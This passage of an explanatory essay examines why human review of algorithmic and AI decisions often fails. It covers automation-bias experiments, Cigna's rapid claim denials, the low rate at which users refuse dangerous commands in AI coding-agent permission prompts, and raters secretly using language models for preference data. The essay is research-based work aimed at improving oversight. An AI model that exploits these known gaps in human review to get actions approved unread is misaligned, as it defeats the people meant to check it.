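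Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on such oversight. Seven called for "meaningful" oversight, but none defined it precisely. Together they suggest that reviewers must have the competence and authority to disagree, understand how the system works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the system's output.

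### The case for keeping a person in charge

An automated system can use only the information it has. A caseworker may know that a claimant missed an appointment because of a hospital stay, and can make an exception that nobody programmed. A person can also listen to an objection and be held responsible for the result.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers can do this job. Green cites an evaluation which found that staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that estimates the risk of child neglect. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine used workers on Mechanical Turk, who had no stake in the task and a reason to finish quickly. Studies of such workers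 may therefore exaggerate how often professionals accept bad advice.

People can also trust machines too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US military academy at West Point and from the general public made an identification, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. This counts against the idea that people simply obey machines, but overseers who reject correct advice also make worse decisions.

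Green concludes that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies call for. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Checking a prediction can be harder than making one, especially if the reviewer can't see how the system reached it. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode an algorithm's advice, but mainly to detain people it had recommended for release.

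Green also objects that a human reviewer makes a bad system easier to adopt. An agency can praise the algorithm for its accuracy and, when critics point to its errors, reply that a person makes the final decision. That reply is falsely reassuring if the person can't catch the errors.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

The best way to measure automation bias is to give people wrong advice on purpose. Researchers did this with 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025, in a randomised trial called *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors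 in three of the cases.

The doctors who received the original recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the errors. If the difference came entirely from the three altered cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 23 percentage points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

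The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, but wrong advice reduced accuracy to well below the unaided level. Whether the advice helps overall therefore depends on how often it is wrong, which a hospital has to measure separately.

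Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which encouraged trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. A real product might make fewer mistakes, which would do less damage in total but might make each mistake harder to notice.

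Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment for *Bias in the Loop*, asking 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each person saw ten tables and had to decide whether the AI's figure for each was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

People caught 82% of spelling mistakes such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When they had to apply the reporting rules to spot an error, they caught only 31%. People more sceptical of AI missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. Seeing three wrong figures at the start didn't make people noticeably more careful with the rest.

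### Approvals by the thousand

Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna had built a system that let its doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

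A former Cigna doctor said of denying claims, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. Two members sued over the system. The Hospitalist reports that Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable" and said it uses technology to check the coding of standard, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster. Some of the rejections may have been correct, but a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim could not have read the medical file.

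Most cases are less extreme, but the workload still limits how much attention a person can give each decision. Someone who approves 400 decisions in an eight-hour day without breaks has an average of 72 seconds for each.

| Time for each decision | Decisions in eight hours |
|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds, the Cigna average | 24,000 |
| 72 seconds | 400 |
| 5 minutes | 96 |
| 12.5 minutes, as in the Pakistani trial | 38 |

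Seventy-two seconds is enough to check a taxi receipt but not a disputed disability claim. Even enough time doesn't guarantee a good check. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study spent about 55 seconds on each table and still missed most of the errors that required them to apply the rules, and the doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes a case. Studies disagree about whether time pressure makes automation bias worse, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, suggests the effect may depend on the task. The calculation can therefore show that a workload is too heavy for careful review, but it can't show that people with a lighter workload will review carefully.

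Programmers who use AI agents approve many small actions. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported an earlier figure from the company of 93%.

Careful and careless reviewers can have the same high approval rate, although some regulators' guidance treats frequent agreement with a system as a sign that nobody is really reviewing it. If 30 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves 97%. Someone who rejects 30 at random also approves 97%, but catches only about one of the dangerous requests.

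Telling these reviewers apart requires knowing which requests are dangerous. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

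The testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Those who reached 50 requests may also have clicked fastest from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. Anthropic published the figures to support a product change that replaces most permission requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, a 13.6% refusal rate for a clearly dangerous command is strong evidence that many people approve such requests without reading them.

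### When the person training a model uses a model

AI developers also depend on human attention to train their models. In a common method, a person compares two answers from a model and picks the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then trains the first to give answers that the second scores highly. Each choice is supposed to record a human preference.

In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. The researchers estimated from the text and the workers' keystrokes that 33–46% had used a language model. In a follow-up study, they estimated that around 30% did. The share fell by about half when they asked workers not to use a model and made copying and pasting harder. The summaries that workers wrote with a model were good but more alike than those written without one.

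The 2026 survey study funded by Prolific found much less AI use. These studies measured AI use in summaries and survey answers. It is harder to detect in ratings of AI answers, because choosing between two options leaves no text for a detector to analyse.

If raters let a language model choose for them, its choices are recorded as human preferences. Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers half the time, while a language model chooses it 80% of the time. If raters pass 30% of the comparisons to that model, the longer answer will be chosen 59% of the time (0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 80%). The developer would then train its next model to write longer answers, believing that people prefer them.

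Collecting more ratings doesn't remove this error, and the common quality check of measuring how often raters agree can hide it. Two people who each judge correctly 70% of the time, and make independent mistakes, agree on 58% of comparisons. If both copy their answers from the same model, they agree on all of them, even if the model is also right only 70% of the time. Beck and colleagues raise the same concern about people who review AI suggestions, because everyone who sees the same suggestion may make the same mistake.

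A language model may still judge some answers better than a tired worker does, and some developers openly use AI feedback for that reason. But if a developer relies on human ratings as an independent check on its model and unknowingly gets another model's ratings instead, it may miss faults that both models share.

### What a personhood credential would add

A company that pays people to rate AI answers could require each rater to have a personhood credential. This would make it much harder for one person to run 500 accounts, but many raters could still paste their questions into the same chatbot. Raters paid by the task would earn more by doing so.

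The credential adds even less when the reviewer is an employee. Suppose Ana reviews benefit decisions for a public office and uses her credential to sign each approval. The signature shows that the approval came from a credential issued to a real person, but not that she opened the file or understood it. Like any other click, the approval could come from an agent she has told to accept everything.

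The signature also doesn't show that Ana was free to refuse. Her manager may expect 400 approvals a day and ask for an explanation only when she disagrees with the system. Article 14 requires that she be able to override the output, but that ability is of little use if she could lose her job for using it too often.

Accountability also requires the office to be able to identify who made a decision if the claimant appeals, and a personhood credential hides this. An ordinary staff login already identifies the person. Adding a face check at each approval would give better evidence that Ana was at her desk, but it would not show whether she had read the file.

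### Ways to make review more reliable

An institution can ask people to make fewer, more important decisions. When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan gives the user something worth judging, though many of these rejections may reflect taste, and the figure doesn't measure how many dangerous plans users approve. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual.

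This is harder to arrange in a benefits office. If software decides the routine cases to leave staff time for difficult ones, it also has to identify which are which, and staff never see the difficult cases it wrongly treats as routine. The routine decisions may also count as "solely automated" under Article 22, which would give claimants more rights.

Limits on workload are simple to enforce but expensive. If a proper review takes five minutes, 400 decisions need about 33 hours of work, or more than four people instead of one. Cigna's 300,000 rejections would have taken 25,000 hours instead of 100, or two months of full-time work for about 75 doctors. An insurer would have a strong reason to send fewer claims to review, which might be good for patients if it paid the rest. But an employer can't assume that staff will use the extra time to read. People who spent longer on the hospital's anti-phishing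 pages did no better overall.

Test cases with known answers directly measure whether a reviewer catches problems. Airport security has long used software called threat image projection, which adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and then tells the screener whether they caught it. People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. The added weapon pictures make threats less rare for the screener and give supervisors a detection rate.

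Such images don't make screening reliable on their own. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover US government testers got banned items through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered searches of people as well as bags, so they don't measure the images' effect, but they show that a system can perform very badly despite regular testing.

An office could plant four wrong recommendations among Ana's 400 each day. If she caught 60 of the 80 planted over 20 working days, the office could estimate that she catches about 65% to 85% of such errors. The planted errors have to be as subtle as real ones. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people caught four in five swapped digits but fewer than one in three of the errors that required them to apply the rules, so a test using only swapped digits would have overstated how well they caught the other errors. The office would also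 have to make sure no planted error affects a real claimant.

Test cases can't show whether Ana or her agent did the reviewing. That may not matter if the office only wants to catch errors, and a good agent might be an improvement. But a high score on them isn't enough if the law requires a person's judgement.

Requiring written reasons can backfire if only people who disagree with the AI have to write them. Green notes that some agencies demand a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override, and lists this among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate. Beck and colleagues tested a milder burden by requiring half of their participants to enter the correct value whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong. These participants objected less often, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was about the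 same. An office that wants its staff to object should therefore ask for reasons for approvals too, perhaps for a random sample, although a language model can write a plausible reason in seconds.

Having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's may help more. Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions. It also prevents a reviewer from merely agreeing with the system. But it takes as long as deciding without the system, so an office that bought the system to save time is unlikely to do this for every case.

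Personal liability would give reviewers a reason to be careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. Beck and colleagues found that offering a small bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, but that is very different from the threat of a lawsuit. A reviewer who fears punishment for approving a mistake may also reject good recommendations, since nobody is likely to sue over, say, an overly cautious loan decision.

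Liability can also fall on the wrong person. After a facial recognition system led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers who had relied on it. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose to adopt the system were more responsible than the officers, who had little control over its design. A reviewer with 72 seconds for each case is in a similar position, because the manager who set the workload decided how much care the reviewer could take.

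Green would therefore require agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to justify it in writing, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval. Results from test cases with known answers could supply some of that evidence. If trained staff with a realistic workload caught only 5% of planted errors, the agency would have to improve the system or the working conditions before using the algorithm, and could not cite the reviewer's signature as a safeguard.
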